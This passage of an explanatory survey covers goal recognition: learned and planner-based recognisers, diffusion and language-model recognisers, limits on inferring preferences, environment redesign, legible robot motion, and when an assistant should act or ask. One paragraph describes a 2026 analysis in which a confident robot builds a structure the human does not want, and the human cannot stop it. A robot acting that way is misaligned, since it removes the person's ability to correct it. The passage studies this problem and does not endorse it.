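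GRAQL also had more information. It received the state in which each action took place, while the planner-based method used only the actions. Without the states, the summed values still worked well for the blocks and Hanoi problems, but on the grid, precision fell to 23%, which is no better than picking one of the four goals at random.

Results were also mixed when the actor took a detour. The experimenters made the actor take two wasteful steps and then recover, and gave the recognisers half of the actions. In the blocks problems, summed values returned the true goal 90% of the time and the KL measure 50%. On the grid, both returned it 50% of the time, while the planner-based method returned it 90% of the time with a precision of 64%.

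Training GRAQL took 500 practice attempts per goal. Increasing this to 30,000 changed the length of the learned plans by only about 5%, and rough values are often good enough to rank goals. Learning still takes more computation than running a planner once per goal, but it happens before the actor appears, so during recognition the program only looks up numbers. GRAQL doesn't need an expert to write out the rules of the environment, but it does need a simulator that applies those rules while it practises.

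### When the candidate goals change

If someone adds a goal, GRAQL has to learn a new value function from scratch. This is a serious drawback for a household robot, which may face new requests every day. Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024) made changing goals part of the problem definition in *ODGR*. Their system learns value functions for a few base goals and combines them to approximate the values for a new one. They showed this was feasible in a simple navigation domain.

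A more general remedy is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a single network that receives both the goal and the state as input. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, trained one for a maze of four rooms by giving it a random destination in each attempt. When an attempt ended in the wrong place, the program relabelled it as a success for the place it had reached, so the network could still learn from it. After about two million updates, the policy was close to optimal for every destination in the maze, and a new goal needed no further training.

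A policy for one fixed destination converged after about 300,000 updates in one run, but had not converged after two million in another. If every single-goal policy converged as quickly as in the first run, training the general policy would take about as many updates as training seven separate ones. These results do not show whether one shared policy recognises goals as accurately as separate ones.

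A recogniser can also store example paths instead of training policies. In *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) sample several near-optimal paths to each goal in advance. They summarise the shape of every partial path as a fixed-length list of numbers, called its *signature*. Paths that begin the same way share a branch of a tree. As the actor moves, the program computes the signature of the path so far and finds the closest branch for each goal, optionally stretching or compressing time so that a slow walker can match a fast one. A branch at distance d scores 1 − exp(−1/d²), which is 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.22 at a distance of 2. A new goal requires new sample paths but no training. Generating those paths requires a description of the environment, so the method mainly replaces planning during recognition rather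 than the model.

The number of possibilities grows much faster with several actors, because the recogniser has to work out who is on which team as well as each team's goal. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) tested this with four actors in two pairs. Each pair built a stack from its own seven blocks, so the pairs never competed for blocks. There are 6 ways to assign the actors to the two workspaces and 1,092 possible stacks per pair, which gives 6 × 1,092 × 1,092, or about 7.15 million, combinations. A single policy network takes a proposed team and goal as inputs and gives the probability of each observed action. A team's score does not depend on the other team's goal, so the score of a combination is the sum of its two team scores. The recogniser can therefore add up the best score for each team and discard a whole assignment if that total is too low to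 enter the top ten. At the last step, it built only 10 complete combinations and returned the same top ten as a search of all 7.15 million. The total running time fell by a factor of only 2.4 to 2.9, because the recogniser still had to compute many of the team scores. It identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average, but both goals only after 6.4 to 7.2 steps, when the stacks were nearly finished. The test used five recorded runs at each of four noise levels.

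### Learning the actor's own habits

GRAQL learns how to reach a goal efficiently, which may not be how the actor reaches it. *GRAIL* gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. She can reach the store equally quickly by walking east then north or north then east, but she always goes north first when she shops, to pass through a park. If she sets off east one morning, her move is equally consistent with both destinations when judged only by efficiency, but someone who knows her habit would infer that she is going to work.

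The habit affects the inference through the likelihood. Suppose she starts east on one in ten trips to the store and on half of her trips to work. With equal priors, if she first moves east, the probability that she is going to work is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83.

GRAIL learns such habits from recordings of the actor pursuing each goal. It trains one policy per goal to imitate the recordings, then compares each observed action with the action each policy would take. It ranks the goals by average squared difference, smallest first. It doesn't produce probabilities, so the 0.83 above is what a full Bayesian version would compute.

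Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, who developed GRAIL, tried three ways of training a policy to imitate recorded behaviour. *Behavioural cloning* trains the policy to predict the action taken in each recorded state. The second method trains the policy against another network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings. The third is similar but also learns a reward function that explains the recordings.

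They recreated the park example on a grid with two goals. After 20% to 40% of the path, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with how often the recogniser finds the true goal. GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about the same as guessing. The gap was this large because the actor always started north for one goal and east for the other, so anyone who had seen the recordings could tell the goals apart from the first move.

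A harder test used an actor that made pointless turns before every move. The table gives F1 scores for this wasteful actor and for an efficient one, with six candidate goals. "Adversarial" is the second imitation method.

| Actor and share of path seen | GRAQL | Cloning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Wasteful, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Efficient, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
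| Efficient, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Cloning beat GRAQL when the actor was wasteful and lost to it when the actor was efficient, except that GRAQL did best with both kinds of actor when there were only two possible goals and 10% of the path was visible. Cloning had only seven recordings per goal to learn from, and a value function trained to find the shortest route better predicts an actor who takes that route. Scores varied a lot between the ten tasks in each setting, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

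Cloning is fast when recordings exist, taking about 5 seconds per goal compared with about 300 for GRAQL. In a second domain, a simulated robot arm with four targets, the researchers had 150 recordings per goal and showed the recogniser only 2% of each movement. When the arm's movements were noisy, GRAIL's F1 score was up to 0.4 higher than DRACO's. DRACO trains a separate policy for each goal by reinforcement learning.

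Someone has to record the actor and label each recording with its goal, which is easy in a simulator but slow in a home. The recordings also have to represent the person being watched. For example, if a visitor who dislikes parks walks east to the store, a policy trained on the resident will wrongly indicate that the visitor is going to the workplace.

How well a learned recogniser transfers to new actors probably depends on how varied its training data is. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four learned models on a standard test set and on actors absent from training. The most accurate model performed about equally well on both. It ranked the true goal first in 36% of cases on both sets halfway along the path, and in 56% and 57% by the end. Its accuracy was still low, since it was wrong in more than 40% of cases even after seeing the complete path.

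### Keeping several goals open

A car on a roundabout follows the same curve whichever exit the driver wants, and only the last part of the path shows which one. Until then, a recogniser should divide its probability among the remaining exits. Classifiers tend not to do this, because standard training pushes the network to put all its probability on the labelled goal, even when the path could still lead to several goals.

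In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) address this with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use. They add random noise to recorded paths until nothing recognisable remains, and train a network to remove the noise step by step, given the coordinates of the destination. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a plausible path to any point, without anyone having to write equations for how cars or pedestrians move.

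For recognition, WoRD runs this process separately for every candidate goal:

1. Take the previous estimate of the path to this goal and add some noise to it. This is much faster than starting from pure noise after each observation.
2. Remove the noise, nudging the path at every step towards the positions observed so far.
3. Measure how closely several such paths fit the observations, and average the results to get the likelihood.
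4. Combine the likelihoods of all the goals with the priors by Bayes' rule.

The fit depends on the squared distances between the observed positions and the corresponding points on the path, scaled to allow for sensor error. If these sum to 2 for exit A and 6 for exit B, the likelihoods are proportional to exp(−1) and exp(−3). With equal priors, A has a probability of 0.88. While the network can still generate natural paths to both exits through the observed points, the totals stay close and so do the probabilities. Once the car begins to turn off, any path to the other exit has to bend awkwardly or miss the observations, so that exit's probability falls.

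Anschel and Keren compared WoRD with five other recognisers, four of which appear in the table. The fifth, a rule based on distance and heading, did worst. The Kalman and particle filters predict movement with hand-written equations. The classifier is a recurrent network trained on the same paths as WoRD. The fourth uses WoRD's network but generates complete paths before comparing them with the observations. The data came from real roundabouts and intersections, and none of the test locations were used in training.

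Each cell gives the share of moments at which the true goal ranked first, then the Brier score, then the average probability given to the true goal in the worst tenth of moments. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all goals, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Method | Vehicles at roundabouts | Pedestrians at intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 53%, 0.42, 0.06 | 31%, 0.48, 0.05 |
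| Particle filter | 63%, 0.31, 0.14 | 54%, 0.36, 0.11 |
| Classifier | 63%, 0.32, 0.05 | 57%, 0.39, 0.04 |
| Same network, compared afterwards | 65%, 0.27, 0.18 | 59%, 0.31, 0.14 |
| WoRD | 71%, 0.22, 0.34 | 66%, 0.25, 0.26 |

The classifier ranked the true exit first about as often as the particle filter did, but in the worst cases it almost ruled that exit out. A car that relied on it would sometimes be unprepared for what the other driver did next. WoRD still gave the true exit about a one-in-three chance in the worst cases. The fourth row suggests that the learned paths and the step-by-step nudging both contributed to the improvement.

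These advantages mattered less in simulated worlds where paths to different goals separated early. In the simplest world, the classifier ranked the true goal first 88% of the time, and WoRD did so 85% of the time. In a world where paths stayed together for longer, the classifier's figure was 68% and WoRD's was 78%.

Anschel and Keren also report how often each method was confident and wrong, meaning it gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92. At the roundabouts, this was 48% for the classifier and 14% for WoRD. These figures can't be shares of all moments, although the paper defines them that way, because the classifier's top-ranked exit was wrong only 37% of the time. They may still be useful for comparing methods, but they don't show how often a car would be misled. WoRD also has a better Brier score than the classifier. WoRD's probabilities are therefore better than those of its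 rivals, although calling them calibrated would require comparing them directly with outcomes.

The network receives the destination as coordinates, so the list of exits can change without retraining, but the list must still include the true exit. When the true exit was missing, WoRD's predictions became less certain, while the Kalman filter assigned high confidence to a wrong exit. WoRD also needs more computation per observation than a Kalman filter and requires a known formula for how the sensor measures position.

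### Language models as recognisers

A large language model has already learned from text about cooking, deliveries and stacking blocks, so it might recognise goals without any training for the task. It can propose hypotheses for a Bayesian method to weigh, or do the whole task itself. In May 2026, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested the second approach on four planning domains: stacking blocks, a student's day on campus, deliveries by truck, and cranes moving containers at a dock. Each prompt contained the domain model, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, with no worked examples. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to one, and then list the goals tied for first place.

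The table shows averages over all problems, which had about 14 candidate goals each. Each cell lists accuracy, then spread. The landmark method is by Pereira and colleagues, used here with no margin. GPT-OSS-20B is a small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Share of actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45%, 1.3 | 67%, 4.9 | 47%, 4.6 | 44%, 4.1 |
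| 50% | 69%, 1.1 | 77%, 2.7 | 45%, 1.7 | 36%, 2.0 |
| 100% | 99%, 1.2 | 97%, 1.3 | 79%, 1.3 | 45%, 1.8 |

Given only a tenth of the actions, all three language models matched or beat the landmark method's accuracy by returning four or five goals instead of one. The landmark method can also trade precision for accuracy by using a wider margin. Its precision was 39%, compared with 28% for GPT-OSS-20B and 15% for GPT-5.4.

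More evidence did not always improve accuracy. When the share of observed actions rose from 10% to 30%, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 47% to 37% while its spread fell from 4.6 to 2.0, so it narrowed its list faster than the evidence justified. GPT-4o was about as accurate with all the actions as with a tenth of them, which the study treats as a failure to use evidence. That is a little too harsh, because GPT-4o's list shrank by more than half as it saw more actions. Its performance was still poor, since it named the right goal less than half the time even when given a complete plan.

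Results varied widely by domain. On campus, where there were only two candidate goals, GPT-4o always included the true one. With a tenth of the actions observed, however, it returned an average of 1.9 goals, so it rarely chose between them. At the dock, where the plans were longest, GPT-5.4 reached 54% and GPT-4o 25% with all actions observed, while GPT-OSS-20B and the landmark method both reached 93%.

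The smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, beat GPT-5.4, but it generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated only about 1,200. Although the prompt asked for the scores before any written explanation, so that the explanation could not influence them, GPT-OSS-20B had probably worked through most problems before it began to answer, because its visible answers were short. If so, the test partly compares how much reasoning each model did, and GPT-5.4 might have done much better with more.

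A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned nothing and reached only 25% with complete plans. Some of the errors may come from the prompt, which did not explain that the observed actions could have gaps. A record in which an actor puts down a block without first picking it up looks like a mistake to anyone who expects the record to be complete. In one problem, Qwen's output labelled such a sequence impossible and did not select a goal. In another, GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same score. The order of the candidates also mattered, and GPT-4o in particular tended to favour the first goal listed.

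The landmark method took 2 to 4 seconds per problem and GPT-5.4 about 16. The language models in this test therefore offered little advantage in domains that have already been modelled. They would be more useful where no domain model exists, but every prompt included one, so the test did not measure how well they perform without it. Familiar names for objects and actions may also have helped the language models, which plan much worse when researchers replace such names with meaningless ones.

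Stronger models have appeared since May 2026, so these scores likely understate what current models can do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026) uses planning problems for a closely related purpose, to test and improve how well language models detect their users' true goals.

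## When behaviour does not settle the goal

An agent's actions may not provide enough evidence to identify its goal, even if a recogniser observes every action correctly and calculates every probability exactly. Faster planning, better likelihoods and more training data help a recogniser use its evidence, but may still leave the goal uncertain.

### Four sources of ambiguity

Two goals may share the same best first steps. *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid with one destination two cells up and two to the right of the actor's start, and another two cells above the first. Every shortest route to the nearer destination is also the beginning of a shortest route to the farther one. There are 6 shortest routes to the nearer destination and 15 to the farther one. If the actor picks at random among the shortest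 routes to its goal, the path it takes to the nearer destination has a probability of 1/6 if that is its goal and 1/15 if its goal is the farther one. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the nearer one has a probability of 0.71 when the actor reaches it. The observer can be certain only once the actor stops or walks on.

The true goal may not be among the candidates. Suppose Alice fills a mug with cold water and carries it to the window sill. These actions have a likelihood of 0.001 if she wants coffee and 0.0001 if she wants juice. With equal priors, coffee gets a seemingly confident posterior of 0.91. Both likelihoods are tiny, which is a warning sign that she may want neither, but the posterior doesn't reflect this because it depends only on their ratio. One remedy is to add "something else" as a candidate. If it has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.01, its posterior is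 0.67 and coffee's falls to 0.30. However, someone has to choose the 0.01, because nobody can calculate how a person with an unknown goal would behave.

Either a wrong belief or a different goal can explain the same act. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player called Alice who holds a full house. Only four tens, an unlikely hand, would beat her, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two goals are opposites, but each explains the call together with the belief that goes with it. A recogniser that infers goals and beliefs together would keep both explanations,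 and only its priors could favour one.

Finally, the recogniser may misjudge how rational the actor is. At the junction described earlier, too high a β would make it overconfident after a single turn. Consistent errors by the actor do more damage than random slips, which tend to cancel out over many observations. Suppose Alice wants to give up biscuits but takes one whenever she passes the tin. A recogniser with β = 1 treats each biscuit as a separate choice by someone who usually acts on her goals. If taking one is 7.4 times as probable for someone who wants biscuits as for someone avoiding them, three evenings raise the odds against her real goal to about 400 to 1. Because her bias does not cancel out, more data only makes the recogniser more confident in the wrong goal.

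### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

In the poker and biscuit examples, the observer has to use one record of behaviour to infer both what the person wants and how she turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann study the general problem, where the goal can be any reward function. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, π, which is what she would do in every possible situation. The observer can therefore predict her perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

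They call the way a person turns a reward function R into a policy her *planner*, p. It includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. A pair of planner and reward function explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every reward function explains the behaviour when paired with some planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
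2. The observer might prefer the simplest pair, as scientists often prefer the simplest theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to generate π, so none can be much simpler than π itself.
3. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as π, because a few lines of code can construct them from it.
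4. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.
5. The sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. The policy does not contain that information.

So a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs over the sensible one, and it cannot distinguish the sensible pair from its reverse. Suppose Alice makes coffee every morning and sometimes spills it. All five explanations in this table predict exactly the same behaviour.

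| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What a spill is |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Usually well, with slips | A mistake |
| Nothing | By a routine that ignores what she wants | Neither good nor bad |
| To do exactly what she does, spills included | Always the best action | What she wanted |
| To do anything except what she does | Always the worst action | Unwanted, like everything else she does |
| To avoid having coffee | Usually badly, with slips | A lucky accident |

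The first row is the sensible explanation, the last row is its reverse, and the three in between are the absurd pairs from step 3.

The steps are not equally well supported. The first has a proof. The third and fourth depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. The fifth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality contain a lot of arbitrary detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those buyers would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's answers may change with the order of the questions.

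In physics, this ambiguity would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, either one will do. But a robot meant to help Alice has to do more than predict her actions. It should fetch the coffee if the first row is true and hide it if the last row is. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result showing that, whatever the robot does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. The robot cannot rule out that reward function, because Alice's behaviour excludes none.

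### What an observer has to assume

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Human psychology can supply some of them. Evans and colleagues, for example, modelled people who plan only a short way ahead or overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred these biases together with the person's preferences. An observer who allowed for such impatience could explain the biscuits without concluding that Alice did not want to give them up.

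Another reply is to observe the actor in more situations. If the poker player knew Bob's cards and still called with a losing hand, she would probably be trying to lose. If an actor always behaves optimally, observing it in varied enough environments settles its reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that variety may not be enough when the actor is irrational, because someone who takes the worst action in every situation will always look like a rational person who wants the opposite.

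An observer who knows how the actor decides may be able to tell such cases apart. If the poker player were a program, an engineer could read its code. One version might estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call when that chance is above one half. Another might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call when it is below one half. The first is trying to win money and the second is trying to lose, but this conclusion holds only if the variables in the code represent what their names suggest.

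A short list of goals avoids part of the problem, because it would leave out candidates such as "to do exactly what she does" or "to avoid having coffee" for Alice's breakfast. But the first step of the argument still applies, because a person who follows a routine that ignores her goals could want coffee or juice. Reversed planners can also cause trouble. An actor who wants B but has a β of −1 tends to pick the worse turn, so at the junction it turns left with probability 0.88, just like an actor who wants A and has a β of 1. If the recogniser treated both values of β as equally likely, the left turn would not help it distinguish between A and B. Recognisers avoid this by assuming that β is positive, which is a normative assumption but usually a safe one. The size of β, the actor's beliefs and the mistakes it makes repeatedly remain uncertain.

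### Changing the environment

An observer who controls the setting can make goals easier to distinguish before anyone acts. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced this problem and a measure of an environment's ambiguity, *worst-case distinctiveness*, for which lower values are better. It is the largest number of steps an efficient actor can take before its goal must show, or more exactly, the length of the longest path that begins an optimal plan for at least two different goals.

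Their example is an airport hall. In the version below, a passenger starts at S and wants to reach either the domestic gates (D) or the international gates (I). She can move up, left or right.

```
D . . . I
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . S . .
```

Each goal is six steps away, four up and two sideways, and there are 15 shortest routes to each. If she is taking a shortest route, a step left rules out I and a step right rules out D. But she can take four steps straight up before she has to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

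If a barrier blocks the move straight up from S, her first step must be to the left or the right, and it reveals her goal. The worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0 because no first step fits both goals. Both goals are still six steps away, though only 5 of the 15 shortest routes to each remain. If the barrier blocked the third upward move instead, she could take two steps up before turning, and the worst-case distinctiveness would be 2.

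Keren and colleagues require that a redesign leave the length of the shortest route to every goal unchanged, so that passengers do not have to travel further to make the observer's task easier. They choose the smallest change that reduces the ambiguity as much as possible. More complicated layouts may need several changes. Ang and colleagues describe a grid with a third destination to the left, where blocking three moves reduces the value from 4 to 2.

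Listing every shortest route would take too long in a large environment, so Keren and colleagues turn the measurement into an ordinary planning problem. The planner moves two imaginary passengers, one to each goal, and minimises their combined number of steps, minus a small discount for each step they take together. With a discount of 0.1, walking up together four times and then separating gives 12 − 0.4 = 11.6, while separating at once gives 12. Staying together for a fifth step would send one passenger two steps out of her way, giving 14 − 0.5 = 13.5. The best plan therefore keeps them together for exactly four steps. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for each pair and takes the largest number of shared steps.

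Once an actor has taken more steps than the worst-case distinctiveness, those steps can be part of an efficient plan for at most one listed goal. If they fit none, the list is incomplete or the actor is not efficient.

The guarantee assumes that actors are efficient, that actions always have their intended results and that the observer sees everything. A 2020 survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, describes what happens without these assumptions. If a move ends in the intended cell only 80% of the time, a step to the right may be an accident. If the passenger is willing to walk four extra steps, she can visit one set of gates and then cross to the other, so even her first six steps do not reveal her goal. The hall would then need a longer barrier. Keren and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extended the measure to inefficient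 actors, whether they are inefficient by accident or on purpose.

A worst-case measure can also give too much weight to a rare confusion, so Wayllace and colleagues proposed a version that weights goals by their prior probabilities. A redesign can also work without barriers, for example by improving the observer's sensors or giving actors information that changes their routes. In a smart home, moving the furniture might make it obvious sooner that someone is approaching a hot oven. However, people do not always want their goals to be obvious, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes goal privacy among the aims a redesign can have.

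### Actors who know they are watched

An actor can also make its own goal clearer. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion, which people often confuse. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines the two by what the observer has to infer. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The most efficient path is usually the most predictable, but it may not be the most legible.

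Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of a red object, and the robot's goal is a green object 20 cm to the right of the red one. An observer with equal priors can compare the two goals by how much closer the hand has come to each. The odds are exp(β × the difference between these two amounts), as in Masters and Sardina's score without the "1 +". This example uses β = 0.2 per centimetre.

| Position of the hand | Closer to green by | Closer to red by | Probability of green |
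|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway along the straight line to green | 22.4 cm | 17.6 cm | 0.72 |
| 20 cm directly in front of green, after swinging right | 24.7 cm | 11.7 cm | 0.93 |

The swing makes the movement 3.6 cm (about 8%) longer, but it also makes the observer much surer of the goal while the hand is still 20 cm away. Dragan and Srinivasa use a similar model of the observer, except that theirs includes all the paths the hand could take, not only the shortest. Their experiments with novice users confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict.

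Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a robot's motion made it significantly more legible as long as the motion did not become too surprising. More surprising motion confused users and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent. This may be because a very strange path makes people suspect a goal they had not considered, a possibility that the robot's model of them leaves out.

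Plans made of separate actions can be legible too. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* found that clearer plans were generally less efficient, and that in some planning domains plans can't be made much clearer. It also stresses that the robot must consider what the observer believes about it. For example, if Alice doesn't know that the robot can't reach the top shelf, she may think the stool is its goal when it goes to fetch one.

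Some actors prefer to be misunderstood, which breaks the keyhole assumption that they are indifferent to the recogniser. If an actor cares what the recogniser concludes, a step towards a goal is weaker evidence for that goal, and a recogniser that ignores this may become confident in the wrong answer. Ang and colleagues add that worst-case distinctiveness is then unsuitable as a measure, because it considers only the shortest routes. They instead model the actor and the observer as opponents in a game, where the actor weighs the length of a route against the risk of early discovery. The best moves for the observer to block then depend on how the actor would respond. Even without such a model, a recogniser can reduce its overconfidence by including the possibility that the actor knows it is being watched.

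### Learning the actor's limits

Some recent research tries to estimate an actor's limitations instead of assuming them. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone who checks several seemingly irrelevant places for a lost phone. A recogniser that assumed perfect memory would classify this search as irrational, but it makes sense if the person has forgotten where they last used the phone.

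They tested the idea in a simulated maze. The actor has to look at an object in a side room, remember it, and walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, each remembered sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing from memory. Simulated actors learned the best strategy for their own θ:

- With θ = 0, the actor looked once and went directly to the right place.
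- With θ = 0.4, it looked for longer before leaving.
- With θ = 0.7, it went back to check again after forgetting.
- With θ = 1, it did not look at all and guessed.

The recogniser reverses this process with weighted particles, as SIPS does, but here each particle is a guess at θ and at what the actor currently remembers. On average, the error in its estimate of θ fell by 90% within 45 steps. Different limits could still be hard to tell apart for a while. When the true value was 0.4, both 0.4 and 0.6 remained plausible partway through.

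Zhu and colleagues then trained a simulated assistant to use these estimates. It rarely interrupted actors with good memories, and it reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen. It told actors with θ of at least 0.9 what to do, because they would forget a reminder immediately.

In these tests, the recogniser was given the maze, the task and a description of how memory fails, and all the actors were simulated. It therefore used a known goal to infer the actor's limitation, which goal recognition usually assumes in order to infer the goal. A household robot might do both. When Alice has told it what she is making, it could estimate how forgetful she is, and it could then use that estimate to infer her goal when she has not told it.

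Some tasks reveal limitations much better than others. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, searched for the most revealing ones. In their task, an actor moves through a branching tree with hidden rewards and can pay to reveal a reward before choosing a path. The simulated actors planned one, two or three steps ahead, and the recogniser had to infer which. For each tree, Dubey and colleagues calculated the *expected information gain*, which is how much the observations should reduce uncertainty on average.

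| Levels in the tree | Expected information gain | Planning depth correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 72% |

In the smallest tree, the observations did not distinguish the three kinds of actor, so the recogniser did no better than chance. Larger trees gave far-sighted actors more opportunity to behave differently. In a separate test, however, the recogniser identified all three planning depths in the five-level tree but only two in the six-level tree, the largest, where one pair of depths produced almost identical behaviour.

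Dubey and colleagues also had the recogniser infer how many revealed rewards the actor could remember, which gave six combinations of memory and planning depth. They report that it identified the simplest of these actors perfectly in the smallest tree, and suggest that small environments suit simple strategies. More likely, the recogniser found all six combinations equally probable in that tree and always returned the first one on its list. This would give an overall accuracy of one in six, which is exactly what it scored.

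## Deciding when to act on an inferred goal

A robot deciding how to act on an inferred goal should consider how bad each possible mistake would be as well as how probable each goal is, so the most probable goal is not always the one to act on. Suppose the robot infers that Alice wants coffee when she actually wants juice. Putting the coffee grounds on the counter wastes a few seconds, but pouring coffee into her only clean glass could make her late for work.

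### Acting, asking or waiting

Suppose the robot gives coffee a posterior of 0.8 and juice 0.2. Correct help is worth 4 points, wrong help costs 10, and asking Alice which drink she wants costs 1, because it interrupts her. The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

- Help with coffee at once: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2
- Ask, then help: 4 − 1 = 3
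- Wait: 0

The robot should ask, even though it is fairly sure of the answer. If p is the probability that the goal is coffee, helping at once is worth 4p − 10(1 − p), or 14p − 10. This is more than the 3 that asking is worth only when p is above 13/14, or about 0.93. If Alice is on the phone and the robot can't ask, it should help when p is above 10/14, or about 0.71, and otherwise wait.

Asking is worth 3 points only if the robot always learns the right answer. If it mishears Alice one time in twenty, asking is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 − 1 = 2.3 points, and helping at once is better when the probability that the robot has inferred her goal correctly is above about 0.88.

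In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied this reasoning to office software. His program, LookOut, examined each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting or see the calendar. It used a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked the user first, or did nothing.

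Unlike the robot in the example above, LookOut had to allow for users who wanted no help at all, and asking them a question gains nothing. Suppose Alice either wants help with coffee, with probability p, or wants to be left alone. Asking is then worth 3 if she wants help and −1 if she doesn't, which averages 4p − 1. This gives two thresholds:

| Probability that Alice wants help | Best choice |
|---|---|
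| Below 0.25 | Wait |
| 0.25 to 0.9 | Ask |
| Above 0.9 | Help at once |

Horvitz points out that these thresholds should change with the situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If that harm is rated 20 instead of 10, the upper threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. LookOut let users set either the values of the outcomes or the two thresholds directly.

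Timing matters too. Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service and found they took longer over longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offers according to the length of the message. His paper does not test whether the thresholds left users better off, but Mutlu still teaches the framework as the foundation for software that acts on its own initiative.

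A robot that never asks may leave the person no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a simple game in which a robot infers from a human's move which of two structures the human wants. If the robot starts out more than 2/3 confident that the human wants an L-shape, a human who wants a square cannot stop it from building the L. This can happen when, for example, the only good move towards the square is also one of two equally good moves towards the L. Making that move only doubles the odds of the square, which is not enough to overcome a prior of more than two to one in favour of the L. Answering a question can change the robot's belief more, because the answer doesn't have to be a move in the game.

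### When the stated probability is wrong

These thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to coffee when the true figure is 0.8. It calculates that helping at once is worth 14 × 0.95 − 10 = 3.3, which is more than the 3 for asking, so it helps. The actual value of helping is 14 × 0.8 − 10 = 1.2. Over 100 such mornings, the robot would give the wrong help 20 times and earn 120 points, whereas asking would have earned 300.

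Underconfidence does less harm in this example. If the robot estimates 0.8 when the true probability is 0.95, it asks unnecessarily and earns 300 points over 100 mornings instead of 330. An error that doesn't cross a threshold makes no difference. The robot should ask at both 0.7 and 0.8, so estimating 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7 doesn't change what it does.

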